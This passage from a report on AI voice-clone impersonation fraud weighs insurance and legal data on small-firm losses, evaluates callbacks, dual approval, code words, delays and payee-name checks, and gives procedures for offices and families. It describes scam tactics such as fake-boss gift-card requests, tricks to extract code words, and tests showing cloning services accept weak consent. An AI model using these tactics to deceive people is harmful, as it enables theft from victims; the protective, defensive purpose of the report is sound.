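If moving the money from each successful theft costs m, the expected profit becomes p(L − m) − c. With m at $10,000, a $50 attempt to steal $50,000 still earns $350 on average. An attempt to steal $8,000 would lose money even if the call were free, because moving the money would cost more than the amount stolen. A gang with only ten usable accounts will also want to use them for the largest thefts it can manage, so it would choose a city over a village.

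This objection is convincing for large bank transfers but less so for small payments. The callers who deceived Deborah Del Mastro collected $5,400 through cash transfers, and the man who posed as the mayor of Bacolod took less than $200. Criminals who can get victims to pay by cash transfer, gift card or cryptocurrency depend much less on mules. A shortage of mules therefore protects a small office's bank account better than it protects an employee whom a fake boss sends to buy gift cards.

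### Insurance claims by company size

Insurers have some of the best data on whether criminals have moved to smaller targets. *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), from the American cyber insurer At-Bay, groups the company's financial fraud claims by the victim's annual revenue. It gives the claim rate as an index, which is useful only for comparing the groups.

| Annual revenue | Claim rate, 2025 (index) | Average stolen | Largest theft | Rate × average, relative to smallest group |
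|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25 million | 114 | $208,000 | $6 million | 1.0 |
| $25–100 million | 326 | $373,000 | $9.65 million | 5.1 |
| $100–500 million | 382 | $460,000 | $5 million | 7.4 |

The smallest companies made fraud claims at less than a third of the rate of the largest. Their rate fell by 8% from 2024 to 2025, while the middle group's rose by 31%. If AI had already made small firms worth attacking in large numbers, their rate should have risen. Perhaps the cost of a tailored attack has not fallen as far as the example assumes, or criminals are using the savings to attack more mid-sized companies.

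Claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, by contrast rose most among At-Bay's smallest customers, who made 21% more of them in 2025. The insurer explains that one gang searched for companies with a particular brand of remote-access equipment and attacked them regardless of size. That attack was scalable in Herley's sense, so being small does not protect a firm once a crime can be automated. Judging by these figures, impersonation fraud does not seem to have reached that point.

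The claim rate combines a and p, since an attack that fails rarely leads to a claim. A low rate among small firms could therefore mean that criminals left them alone or that they tried and failed. Larger companies also have more employees to deceive, so a bookkeeper at a small firm may still be more likely to face a fraud personally than a clerk at a large one. The data cover only insured companies, and they are only indirect evidence about cloned voices because 82% of the fraud claims began with email.

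Chubb's findings on small firms differ between the United States and Europe. In its American data, the average cost of a claim stayed stable for small and medium businesses in 2025 but nearly doubled for those with at least $1 billion in revenue, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). In Europe, Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) says that claims from small and medium firms rose sharply in both number and cost. Both reports cover every kind of cyber claim, so ransomware or lawsuits could explain the difference.

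### Why an attack might succeed more easily

Large finance departments usually practice separation of duties, which means no single employee can set up a supplier, approve a payment, send it and check the bank statement. In an office with one treasurer, the same person may do all four. An impostor then has to convince only the treasurer, and nobody else sees the payment until something goes wrong.

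The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independently they judge the request. If a fraud convinces 40% of employees and two people assess it independently, it will convince both only 16% of the time. If the second person approves 90% of what the first approves, the fraud succeeds 36% of the time, hardly less than the 40% with one person. Small offices are at a disadvantage because they have few people to choose from, and those few work closely together.

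Small organizations also handle payments more informally. The owner of a family firm may start half of all payments with a call or text, so a fake request looks like the real ones, whereas a call from the chief executive asking for a wire transfer would be strange at a company that requires a purchase order for every payment. An employee at the family firm may also find it harder to refuse, because the caller seems to be the owner, who decides whether she keeps her job.

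Staff turnover can make this worse. When the only treasurer leaves, her replacement may have nobody to explain which requests are normal. The Bacolod cashier was in her second week, and new employees failed disproportionately often in the phishing tests by Tóth and colleagues.

Large businesses are better prepared than small ones. According to DSIT, 84% of large British businesses had given staff cybersecurity training or run awareness activities in the past year, compared with 19% of all businesses, most of which are very small. Large businesses were also more likely to have a formal incident response plan (76%, compared with 21% of businesses with fewer than ten employees). But 44% of these very small businesses paid an outside security provider, so a business without security staff may still have help. The survey did not cover whether businesses call back before changing a supplier's bank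 details, which would matter more against impersonation.

Small offices may also be better than large organizations at spotting an impostor. The treasurer may know that the mayor is at his daughter's wedding, that he never discusses money by phone, or that the drainage contractor was paid last week. She may be able to walk down the hall and ask him. An employee at a multinational can't easily tell whether the chief executive is planning a secret acquisition. Experiments have had mixed results on whether people recognize clones of familiar voices, but knowing someone's habits and schedule could expose an impostor even if the voice is perfect.

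None of the experiments with staged calls compared small offices with large ones, so nobody has measured which of these effects is stronger. Having security staff is a poor substitute for checking payments. Security teams mostly protect computers and networks, and a finance employee may send an authorized payment without ever involving them. Baltimore, a large city, lost $1.5 million, which Security Boulevard attributes partly to lax verification in the city's accounts payable department. The companies in the largest known impersonation cases, such as Arup, were also big enough to employ security teams.

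### Less shared help for American local governments

Many American towns relied on the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) instead of their own security staff. MS-ISAC, run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, warns state and local governments about attacks and helps them detect intrusions. Federal money made membership free for more than 20 years. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reports that this funding ended in September 2025 and that MS-ISAC then began to rely on membership fees.

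Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that by mid-June 2026, the center's membership had fallen about 70%, from 18,574 organizations to 5,618. Fees depend on an organization's budget. Of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, 254 received free or discounted membership. Senator Mark Warner had drafted a bill to restore the funding.

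The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, says it still offers local governments grants, free tools and advice, but it has lost many staff, and officials told Cybersecurity Dive that they were unsure how much they could rely on it. Not every state regretted leaving the MS-ISAC. Kentucky reviewed its own programs and decided that membership was not worth the price.

Losing these services probably has only a small effect on AI impersonation attacks. Intrusion sensors may help a town detect a break-in to its email, which would keep criminals from learning about unpaid invoices. A warning about fake calls in another county could also put a clerk on guard. But no sensor on the town's network will detect a call to the treasurer's cell phone. The effect on insurance could matter more, because insurers consider membership when they set premiums.

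### What a loss does to a small budget

Small organizations are at the clearest disadvantage when a theft is measured against their income. At-Bay does not publish its customers' average revenue, so this comparison assumes $5 million a year for a typical company in its smallest group and $200 million for one in its largest. The average theft in each group would then cost the smaller company 4.2% of annual revenue and the larger one 0.23%. At a 5% profit margin, that would be 83% of a year's profit for the smaller company and less than 5% for the larger one.

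The smaller company still loses a larger share of its revenue to fraud after allowing for its lower claim rate. In the last column of At-Bay's figures, the average customer in the largest group loses 7.4 times as much to fraud as one in the smallest group. If the larger company has 40 times the revenue, the smaller one loses more than five times as much per dollar of revenue. The exact ratio depends on the assumed revenues, but the smaller company loses more per dollar as long as the larger one has more than 7.4 times its revenue, which is very likely given the limits of the two groups.

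Losses can also fall unevenly on public bodies. One theft cost the village of Greenwich, Ohio, more than $130 per resident. A town can usually draw on reserves or raise taxes, but a ten-person firm that loses $200,000 may be unable to pay its staff.

Insurance data can overstate the typical loss because organizations rarely file claims for small thefts. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) puts the average cost of a claim involving social engineering, or fraud by deception, at $106,000 for smaller companies between 2020 and 2024, and $74,000 for 2024 alone. But the study counts companies with up to $2 billion in revenue as "smaller", and their average revenue is $108 million, so most are far larger than a village office.

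The same study supports the view that the largest losses fall on large organizations. It found that 24% of claims from companies with at least $2 billion in revenue cost $5 million or more, compared with 0.7% of claims from smaller companies. These figures include ransomware and other attacks as well as fraud.

### Who bears the loss in the United States

American law usually leaves the loss with the organization that sent the money. Bank transfers between businesses fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. If an impostor tricks an employee who has the authority to send a payment into sending one, the bank can generally treat it as the organization's own instruction. Federal law protects consumers from electronic transfers that someone else makes without their permission, but generally not from payments they were tricked into sending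 themselves.

A victim can try to recover the money from the bank that received it, but a 2025 appeals court decision shows how difficult this is. Quimbee's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* describes how a hacker broke into the email of a supplier, Olympic Steel, and gave its customer Studco new bank details. Studco sent four payments totaling $558,868.71. The payment orders named Olympic Steel, but the account number belonged to Lesa Taylor, who had been duped into acting as a money mule.

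A trial court held the credit union that received the money responsible. According to Orrick's *Fourth Circuit reverses decision in 550K ACH transfer fraud case* (2025), the judge found that reasonable procedures would have revealed that the name and account number did not match when the first payment arrived. The appeals court reversed the decision. Hardy, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge*, explain that a receiving bank is liable only if it actually knew of the mismatch, not if it merely should have known.

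Katten's *The More You Know Can Hurt You* reports that the appeals court also listed warning signs Studco had missed. The email came from the wrong domain, the new account was in Virginia although Olympic was based in Ohio, and the instructions contained nonsensical errors. A second employee might catch such details. The law therefore holds a two-person office to much the same standard of caution as a company with a finance department.

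### Who gets reimbursed in the United Kingdom

British rules treat some small organizations much better. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorized push payment (APP) scams, in which someone is deceived into sending a bank transfer. The requirement covers individuals, charities with annual income below £1 million, and microenterprises, which are businesses with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets (Payment Systems Regulator, *APP scams reimbursement requirement*, 2025).

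The bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. It can refuse if the victim was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. The following hypothetical victims each lose £60,000 through a transfer between British banks.

| Victim | Reimbursement the bank must pay |
|---|---|
| Parent deceived by a distress scam | At least £59,900 |
| Firm with 6 employees and £500,000 in turnover | At least £59,900 |
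| Charity with an income of £400,000 | At least £59,900 |
| Firm with 30 employees | None |
| Charity with an income of £2 million | None |

A firm with 30 employees is unlikely to have security staff, but it is too large for the scheme to cover. Public bodies are not on the regulator's list either. Even covered victims get nothing from the scheme if the money went abroad or they paid in cryptocurrency, which excludes many of the methods criminals used in the known cases.

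Banks reimbursed 88% of the money lost to scams covered by the reimbursement rules in the 18 months to March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), and rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not been careful enough. The figures do not separate businesses from individuals. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) gives a rate of 65% when losses outside the rules are included, up from 54% before the rules took effect. The regulator plans to begin a formal consultation on the policy in December 2026.

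The rules may also make theft harder. *FPS Reimbursement Rules Schedule 4* (2026) requires the bank that received the stolen money to pay half of the reimbursement, which gives it a financial reason to find and close mule accounts. That should raise m in the attacker's arithmetic. The American credit union in the Studco case had no such incentive because it owed nothing unless it knew about the mismatch.

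### What insurance covers

An organization that can't recover its money from a bank may have insurance, but cyber policies often set a separate, lower limit for social engineering. For example, if a firm's policy has a $1 million limit but covers only $100,000 for payments that employees were tricked into making, the insurer pays at most $100,000 of a $400,000 loss. Some policies also require the employee to have verified the request, so the insurer can deny the claim if the employee didn't.

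The share of stolen money that victims recover varies widely. Peterborough, New Hampshire, lost $2.3 million to an email scam, and officials in three other towns told the Ledger-Transcript (2021) that insurance had not covered most of their own losses in similar frauds. An Ohio county recovered all of the $450,120.58 it sent to a false supplier in 2024. The Ohio Auditor of State reports that the county got $184,073.73 back from the bank and $263,546.85 from its insurer, and that the remaining $2,500, its deductible, was also repaid.

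Many small organizations have no cyber insurance. In the British survey, 47% of businesses had some form of it, compared with 55% of those with 10 to 49 employees and 61% of those with 50 to 249. The overall figure is lower because most businesses have fewer than 10 employees. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that 64% of claims closed by the insurer Coalition left the customer with nothing to pay. This shows how valuable a policy can be, but insurers' figures leave out victims without one.

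Recovering stolen money also depends on how soon someone notices the theft. At-Bay recovered at least some of the money for 70% of fraud victims who reported it within three days, 53% of those who took 4 to 14 days, and 28% of those who took 15 to 30. Some of this difference may arise because easily spotted thefts are also easier to reverse, but criminals do use the extra time to move money out of reach.

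At-Bay does not break these rates down by company size. Small offices may well take longer to report a theft, because the person who sent the payment often also checks the bank statement and believes the payment was genuine. The theft may then stay hidden until the real supplier asks for its money weeks later. Even a short delay can be costly. In the invented town, keeping the payment secret from Friday until Monday, as the false mayor demanded, would use up most of the three days in which victims have the best chance of recovering their money.

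## Which verification practices work

A good verification practice requires something a voice clone cannot supply before a payment is made, such as control of a phone number on file or a second person's login. The case for callbacks and dual approval is strong in theory, but no published trial appears to have tested either against a cloned voice. The best experiment on any of these practices tested an easy way to cancel or postpone a payment. Most of the other evidence comes from failed attacks and expert advice.

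### Attacks that failed

In April 2024, a LastPass employee ignored a voicemail in the chief executive's cloned voice. *Attempted Audio Deepfake Call Targets LastPass Employee* (Kosak, 2024) reports that the unusual channel and the forced urgency made the employee suspicious. The employee told the security team, and nobody needed to make a callback.

Criminals targeting WPP, a British advertising group, created a WhatsApp profile with a photograph of its chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with a senior colleague. Marketing Beat reports that they played a voice clone and YouTube footage in the meeting, posed as Read in the chat window, and tried to get money and confidential information for a supposed new business. WPP credited its staff's vigilance, but that doesn't explain what they did to stop the fraud.

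Companies tend to publicize the attacks they stop, and nobody counts the calls that succeed despite a rule. Imagine that 1,000 fake calls reach offices with a callback rule, another 1,000 reach offices without one, and 950 fail in each group. The rule made no difference, but the offices that have it could still report 950 successes.

Reports of the known attempts on small organizations in 2025 are less detailed, and it is unclear whether any involved a voice clone. The restaurant owner in Bacolod checked the false mayor's order with a city employee, and the contractor in Minneapolis saw that the planning invoice had the wrong amount and payment method. Both compared the request with information that did not come from the impostor.

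### Callbacks

For a callback, an employee takes the requester's number from a record that predates the request, such as a signed contract or a staff list. She dials the number herself and does not pay if nobody answers. If the person answers, she asks what they requested before she gives any details, then writes down whom she spoke to and when.

Calling the mayor back on a known number works even against a perfect voice clone, because the treasurer's call goes to the mayor's phone no matter who called her first. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) calls this "out-of-band" verification and argues that a criminal would have to compromise two separate channels to defeat it. The paper proposes a framework but does not test it.

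Calling back a number that the requester supplied is useless, because a check helps only if genuine and fraudulent requests are likely to produce different answers. Suppose a treasurer receives an email from someone claiming to be the mayor and thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that the request is genuine. If she calls the number in the email, either the mayor or an impostor would confirm the request, so the odds stay at 9 to 1.

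If the treasurer calls the mayor's number on file instead of the one supplied in the request, the mayor might confirm 95% of genuine requests. Perhaps 1% of fraudulent requests would also be confirmed, because the criminal had taken over the line. A confirmation would then multiply the odds that the request is genuine by 95, from 9 to 1 to 855 to 1. Calling the supplied number can even do harm, because the treasurer then believes she has checked the request, like an employee who phones a fake lawyer on a fake chief executive's instructions.

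Criminals can also tamper with the phone numbers an office keeps on file. They might ask the office to update a supplier's number, then send new bank details a few weeks later, so that the office's call to verify the change reaches them. The FBI recommends confirming any new number or platform through one already confirmed.

An incoming call can't replace a callback. BMO, a bank that advises local governments on fraud, lists deepfake calls among the ways criminals get past phone approvals. If an office requires only that requests be confirmed by phone, a criminal can call first and give the confirmation.

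The rule should also cover calls from the bank. *Small business owner loses $15,000 to fraudulent bank call* (Matarese and Hanford-Ostmann, 2026) describes a man who thought he was locking his account against fraud while the caller was emptying it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* recommends that British customers hang up and dial 159, a shared number for reaching their bank.

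Some of the best evidence for callbacks comes from frauds that succeeded, because it is less skewed by companies' habit of publicizing the attacks they stop. Arshad recounts that Deborah Del Mastro learned her daughter was safe as soon as she phoned her. The Arup employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office, and the woman in Tennessee who paid someone posing as a sheriff's captain discovered it by visiting the real captain. Each check exposed the fraud immediately, but the victims made them after the money had gone.

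A callback is less useful if nobody answers, as the father in Los Angeles found when he reached his son's voicemail. A family needs a second person to call, such as a roommate or employer.

Employees may also skip the callback. The treasurer of the West Geauga school district in Ohio said this happened before the district paid a false supplier. If callbacks catch 99% of frauds but employees make only 60% of the calls they should, the rule stops about 59% of frauds. An auditor can check for skipped calls by comparing every change of bank details with a log of callbacks.

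### What an authenticated caller number proves

An employee might be tempted to skip the callback when her phone marks the caller's number as verified. American phone companies use STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the company where a call starts attaches a digital signature to the calling number and grades how much it knows about the caller.

| Grade | What the originating company vouches for |
|---|---|
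| A | It knows the customer, and the customer may use this number |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use this number |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network |

The receiving company checks the signature and may show a check mark on the recipient's phone. Even grade A does not identify the speaker or show that the caller is honest. A criminal who rents a number can get a valid signature for it, and someone who steals the mayor's phone can call from the mayor's authenticated number.

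A company can also assign the wrong grade. The provider that carried the 2024 Biden robocalls gave them grade A although the number was spoofed. Legitimate calls can lose their signatures when they pass through older phone equipment, so a missing check mark is weak evidence of fraud. The system does not cover WhatsApp or Signal calls.

Caller-number authentication can make it harder to fake a mayor's number, but it does not help when an impostor calls from an unfamiliar number and gives an excuse for it. The FBI notes that scammers who text typically use software to generate numbers that do not belong to a specific phone or subscriber.

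### Dual approval

In a secure form of dual approval, one employee enters a payment on the bank's website and another logs in with their own password to release it. BMO recommends the same control for changes to suppliers' records. A caller can't use a cloned voice to log in, and the second employee may not have heard the call.

A second approver helps far less if they usually defer to the first. If each employee is deceived by 10% of frauds, two who judge independently will both approve 1% of them. If the second instead approves 80% of the frauds the first approved, 8% will get through.

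An office can greatly reduce that 8% by having the second person make the callback. Suppose 1% of frauds go undetected after a callback. If the second person makes the call nine times out of ten and otherwise follows the first employee as before, they approve 8.9% of the frauds that reach them (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80%).

| What the second person does | Share of frauds that pass |
|---|---|
| There is no second person | 10% |
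| Judges the request independently | 1% |
| Approves 80% of what the first approved | 8% |
| Usually makes a callback, otherwise follows the first | 0.9% |

A deferential colleague who usually calls back to verify a request protects the office about as well as an independent one who only reads it. This helps small offices because assigning someone a phone call is easier than making them more skeptical of their coworkers.

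Dual approval fails if both people share a password, or if the office accepts one approval by phone. If the owner of a family firm can approve payments by calling the bookkeeper, a criminal can do the same with a clone of the owner's voice. A rule that covers only large payments encourages criminals to split the sum into smaller ones. A second approver may not help if the criminal reaches both people, as happened to Del Mastro and her husband.

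In the best-known success, the operations department of a New York investment firm stopped a $2.85 million transfer. The public account does not explain what made the department suspicious. The case is still more informative than most stopped attacks, because the fraud had already deceived one employee and would probably have succeeded without a second check.

### Code words

A family should agree on its code word in person. Whoever answers an urgent call should ask for the word without saying it or hinting at it. This works even against a perfect voice clone, because the criminal still has to know the word.

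For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people about proving their identity to government services. Several relied on the phone because they had trouble with websites that require a selfie or a photo of an ID, so they could not easily replace voice with a visual check. One woman described fake family emergency calls to older people she knew, including a neighbor who lost $15,000. Her family, in the United States, then agreed on code words so that they could recognize a real call for help.

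Her account shows why a family might adopt a code word, but not whether the word has ever stopped a scam. The FBI also recommends a secret word, as does Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies how voices persuade people and whom Arshad interviewed. This is only expert advice, and no one appears to have counted how often families remember the word or ask for it during a frightening call.

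In a panic, the person who should ask for the code word is more likely to forget to ask, and a relative who really is in trouble is more likely to forget the word. A caller's failure to give it is a reason to call the relative but doesn't prove fraud. A supposed kidnapper can also refuse to let the "daughter" speak again, so the parent still can't tell whether the call is real.

Criminals can trick someone into revealing the code word. A caller imitating a son's voice might say, "I can't think, is it the dog's name?" and wait for his mother to correct him. Criminals could also call the son first in his mother's voice and ask him to remind her of the word. A family should choose a word unrelated to its pets, schools or birthdays, keep it out of group chats, and replace it after anyone uses it on a call.

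Xavier suggests that offices could have anyone who requests an unusual payment approve a phone notification or read out a one-time code. Reading codes aloud is a dangerous habit, because criminals also ask for login codes to break into accounts. The FBI advises people never to give a two-factor code to anyone by email or message. A notification in an app that the office already uses would be safer, although a callback serves the same purpose without new technology.

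### Questions only the real person can answer

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive stopped an attempted fraud by asking about a book. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that the executive first received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They mentioned a big acquisition, told him to be ready to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and said that Italy's market regulator already knew about the deal. The messages did not come from Vigna's usual business number, and the profile picture was different.

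The caller then imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent convincingly. He said he was using another phone because the matter was confidential. He also said the deal might face problems related to China and needed a currency hedge. The executive became suspicious and noticed slight mechanical intonations. "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," he said. When he asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

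The question was a good test because its answer, *Decalogue of Complexity*, came from a recent private conversation. An attacker could not learn what Vigna had said to one colleague by cloning his voice. The executive also knew the answer, so he could have caught a wrong guess.

The new number, the strange request and the voice had made him suspicious before he asked the question, so the case can't show how often a question would protect someone who believes the caller. The account also comes from anonymous sources, and Ferrari declined to comment. But the caller's reaction is good evidence that the question ended the attempt. No one outside WPP has equally good evidence that staff vigilance stopped the attempt there.

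Verification questions fail when the criminal can find the answer. A stolen email account may reveal what two colleagues discussed last week, and public records may contain a mother's maiden name. The woman whose family adopted code words gave false answers to official security questions because the true ones could appear in an obituary. Oommen and Sharma point out that someone who forgets an invented answer can lose access to the account.

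An impostor can also avoid answering by acting offended or claiming there is no time. A junior employee may find it hard to press a boss who does this. Wharton (2026), in *How Special Districts Can Spot AI Deepfake Scams*, recommends that employers give staff explicit permission to slow down and verify requests, even from a board president or fire chief. She writes for special districts, which are local public bodies that provide services such as water or fire protection and often have one employee doing several jobs. Her advice is sensible but untested, and it would help staff make callbacks as well as ask questions.

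### Waiting periods

An office can decide in advance that the first payment to any new account will wait until the next business day. The delay removes the time pressure that an impostor uses to prevent checks, however convincing the faked voice is. But waiting doesn't reveal fraud by itself, so someone has to use the time to make a callback or consult a colleague.

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports the best experiment on interrupting payments, from the United Kingdom. Participants faced three payment tasks in a simulated banking app: a kitchen remodeling bill, a laptop from Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax payment. One of the three was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants earned rewards for making the genuine payments and avoiding the fraudulent one.

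The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight versions of the app. One resembled the apps that banks already used. Others added warnings about losing money, or prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank. Some versions showed warnings mainly for payments that the software flagged as risky.

People who had both the buttons and the risk-based warnings were 81% less likely to make the fraudulent payment than those with the ordinary app. Warnings that appealed to social norms and fear of loss reduced fraudulent payments by only 18%. When the fraud came in the third task, these warnings no longer had a statistically significant effect, but the buttons still reduced fraudulent payments by 94%.

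This is strong evidence that an easy way to postpone or cancel a payment can help people act on their doubts, but weaker evidence for a compulsory delay. Participants chose whether to postpone, and the two buttons appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of waiting from that of canceling. A third of the payments were fraudulent, far more than in ordinary life, and nobody was on the phone telling participants to ignore the screen. Of the 15,888 people in the sample, 8,958 completed all three tasks.

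A real scammer would try to talk the victim past the buttons, and some victims mislead their banks, as the Los Angeles father did. Criminals can also wait out a delay. One man posed as a Swiss entrepreneur's business partner in calls over two weeks.

Banks can impose some delays themselves. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) explains that since October 30, 2024, British payment companies have been able to hold an outgoing payment for longer if they suspect fraud. The evaluation did not measure the effect of this power.

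According to BMO, a U.S. rule in force since September 18, 2026 lets a receiving bank delay access to suspicious payments sent through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network for transfers between banks. The rule does not apply to wire transfers, so it would not have protected the treasurer in the invented town.

### Checks that the payee's name matches the account

In Britain, a service called Confirmation of Payee lets a customer's bank check with the receiving bank whether a new payee's name matches the account details. The customer sees the result before paying. The European Union's version is called Verification of Payee.

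A payee-name check works even against a perfect voice clone when a criminal claims that a real supplier has changed banks, because the new account belongs to someone else. In the Studco case in the United States, this check would have given the company a chance to notice the mismatch before the money left.

Checking that the payee's name matches the name on the account does not help when the impersonator has given a reason to pay someone by that name. If a criminal posing as the mayor tells the treasurer to pay a contractor she has never heard of, and has opened an account in that contractor's name, the names will match. A criminal posing as a lawyer can likewise say that the money must go to a particular person's account.

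American offices can test whether a supplier's account can receive money by sending a prenote, which is a payment instruction for zero dollars. BMO suggests validating suppliers' accounts with prenotes or other tools. However, a prenote does not normally check the owner's name, so an account like the money mule's in the Studco case could pass.

British evidence on name checks is encouraging but vague. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2022) cites "some evidence" that less fraudulent money was arriving in accounts, and the regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) says the checks had helped slow the growth of some scams. Both relied partly on anecdotes from companies that offered the service.

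The FSCP, a panel that represents consumers to Britain's financial regulator, noted that criminals running the relevant scams had also shifted to receiving money through payment companies that did not offer the check. Suppose 100 scams send money to participating banks and 100 to other companies. If the check moves 40 from the first group to the second, the participating banks will see a 40% fall although the total has not changed. The panel nevertheless agreed with the regulator that there would have been more fraud without the check.

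The name-checking service now covers over 99% of transfers on Faster Payments, the British instant-payment system, so criminals have fewer ways to avoid it. The Payment Systems Regulator reports more than two million checks a day and calls the service a "significant success story", but gives no figures for the relevant scams before and after it was introduced. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that losses fell by around 21%, or £73 million a year, after banks were required to reimburse victims, but it did not evaluate name checks.

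The European evidence is newer and consists mostly of usage figures. The European Payments Council's *2025* (2026) reports that the EU scheme launched on October 5, 2025 and has more than 2,700 participants. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, counted 57.4 million checks in the first five months of its own service. The bank says the service has prevented payments to accounts with the wrong name, but these include honest mistakes as well as fraud.

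False alarms are a serious problem with payee verification. Natixis' *Verification of Payee* reports that 80% of 180 million checks in France in the first month produced a full or partial match. The other 36 million did not, although the great majority must have been for genuine payments. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* attributes such mismatches to shortened names, aliases and accounts held on behalf of others, and warns that frequent mismatches can teach customers to ignore the message.

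Natixis also found that the name checks had little effect on the number of transfers, which suggests that most people who saw a mismatch either corrected the name or paid anyway. A treasurer should therefore call the supplier if the name doesn't match, and shouldn't skip the call just because it does.

### A procedure for a three-person office

This version assumes a manager, a clerk and a treasurer. It combines the practices above, and nobody has tested the combination.

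**Set up once**

1. Make a paper list of phone numbers for the staff, the bank and regular suppliers. Take them from contracts or the bank's official documents, and confirm any change by calling the old number.
2. Have the bank require one person to enter each payment and another to release it. Never share passwords or accept an approval by phone, text or email.
3. Name an outside backup, such as a board member, who can release payments when someone is away.
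4. Have the manager sign a statement that staff may delay any payment to check it, including one the manager has requested.

**For a new payee, new bank details or an unexpected request**

1. End the call or leave the message unanswered. If the request demands secrecy, tell a colleague immediately.
2. The treasurer enters the payment but can't release it.
3. The clerk calls the requester on the listed number and asks what they requested. For new bank details, the clerk calls the supplier, even if the manager passed them on.
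4. The clerk checks the amount and account number with that person, and logs the name, number and time.
5. Use a payee-name check if the bank offers one. Stop if the name does not match.
6. Wait until the next business day before paying a new account. The clerk then releases the payment if every check has succeeded.
7. If the clerk received the request, the manager or the backup makes the callback and releases the payment. Nobody releases a payment they requested.

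An office that has already paid a criminal should call the bank's fraud department at once, then the police, without waiting to find out whether the voice was a clone.

### A procedure for a family

**Set up once**

1. Write down each relative's number, and the numbers of two people who are likely to know where that relative is.
2. Choose a code word in person. Practice asking for it every few months.

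**When a caller says a relative is in danger or under arrest**

1. Hang up and call the relative. If you are too frightened to hang up, write a note asking someone else to call from another phone.
2. If the relative doesn't answer, try the two other people. Do not treat voicemail as confirmation.
3. If you are still on the line, ask for the code word without giving any hints. Keep trying to reach the relative even if the caller gets it right.
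4. If the caller mentions an arrest, look up the jail or court yourself and call it. Do not use a number from the caller or from a "lawyer".
5. If you still can't reach the relative and the caller threatens violence, call the police. Tell them that it may be a scam and that you have not confirmed where the relative is.
6. Do not send cash, gift cards, cryptocurrency or a transfer while you are checking. If a bank employee asks what the money is for, tell the truth.

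Anyone who has already paid should immediately ask the bank or transfer company to stop the payment. They should then change the code word if anyone said it during the call.

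## What voice-cloning providers do to limit misuse

Voice-cloning companies can refuse to clone anyone who has not agreed to it. This safeguard acts earlier than callbacks and code words, which protect people after a criminal has cloned a voice. Independent tests in 2025 and 2026 found that several popular services made little effort to prevent cloning without consent. Some companies now describe stronger checks, but outsiders have little evidence of how often those checks work.

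### The Consumer Reports test

The best-known test is *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which the American consumer organization Consumer Reports published in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice on six products using existing audio, according to IT Brew (2025). A criminal could try much the same thing with a downloaded recording of a council meeting.

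| Product | Price of a clone | Proof of consent required |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $5 | A ticked box or similar statement |
| Speechify | Free | A ticked box or similar statement |
| PlayHT | Free | A ticked box or similar statement |
| Lovo | Free | A ticked box or similar statement |
| Resemble AI | $1 | Audio recorded live |
| Descript | Free | A recorded statement of consent |

Of the six providers, only Descript and Resemble AI had a technical step that checked whether the speaker had agreed. The other four relied on the customer's word. Claburn adds that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked new customers only for a name and an email address.

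News reports disagree on how many products failed. Consumer Reports counts four, while NBC Miami says five had safeguards that were easy to bypass. The fifth is Resemble AI, which requires a live recording. The researchers got around that rule, but IT Brew notes that the resulting clone was not "compelling". Four is the fairer count, because the rule did make a convincing imitation harder to produce.

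Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study's sample was small, that some of the information came from the companies themselves, and that not all of them replied. These limits matter little for the main finding, because a ticked box can't show that a speaker agreed, however many products or voices the researchers test. An earlier investigation by the news outlet Proof, in 2024, similarly found that most of the eight cloning platforms it examined made little or no attempt to confirm consent, according to Senator Maggie Hassan's letters to four providers (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

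### What has changed since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the six-product test. The closest thing is a 2026 test of one of the six, Speechify, in the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the complaint for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general.

The testers opened accounts with only an email address. Speechify asked them to read a script aloud and tick a box saying they had the right to use the voice. The testers found that this apparent consent check did not confirm that a live, willing speaker had read the script. They cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure.

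They then tested the voices with several scripts from known scams, and Speechify generated them all without a warning. In one script, a boss stuck in a confidential meeting asked an employee to buy gift cards. In another, a frightened grandchild needed $5,000 for bail and begged the listener not to tell Mom and Dad.

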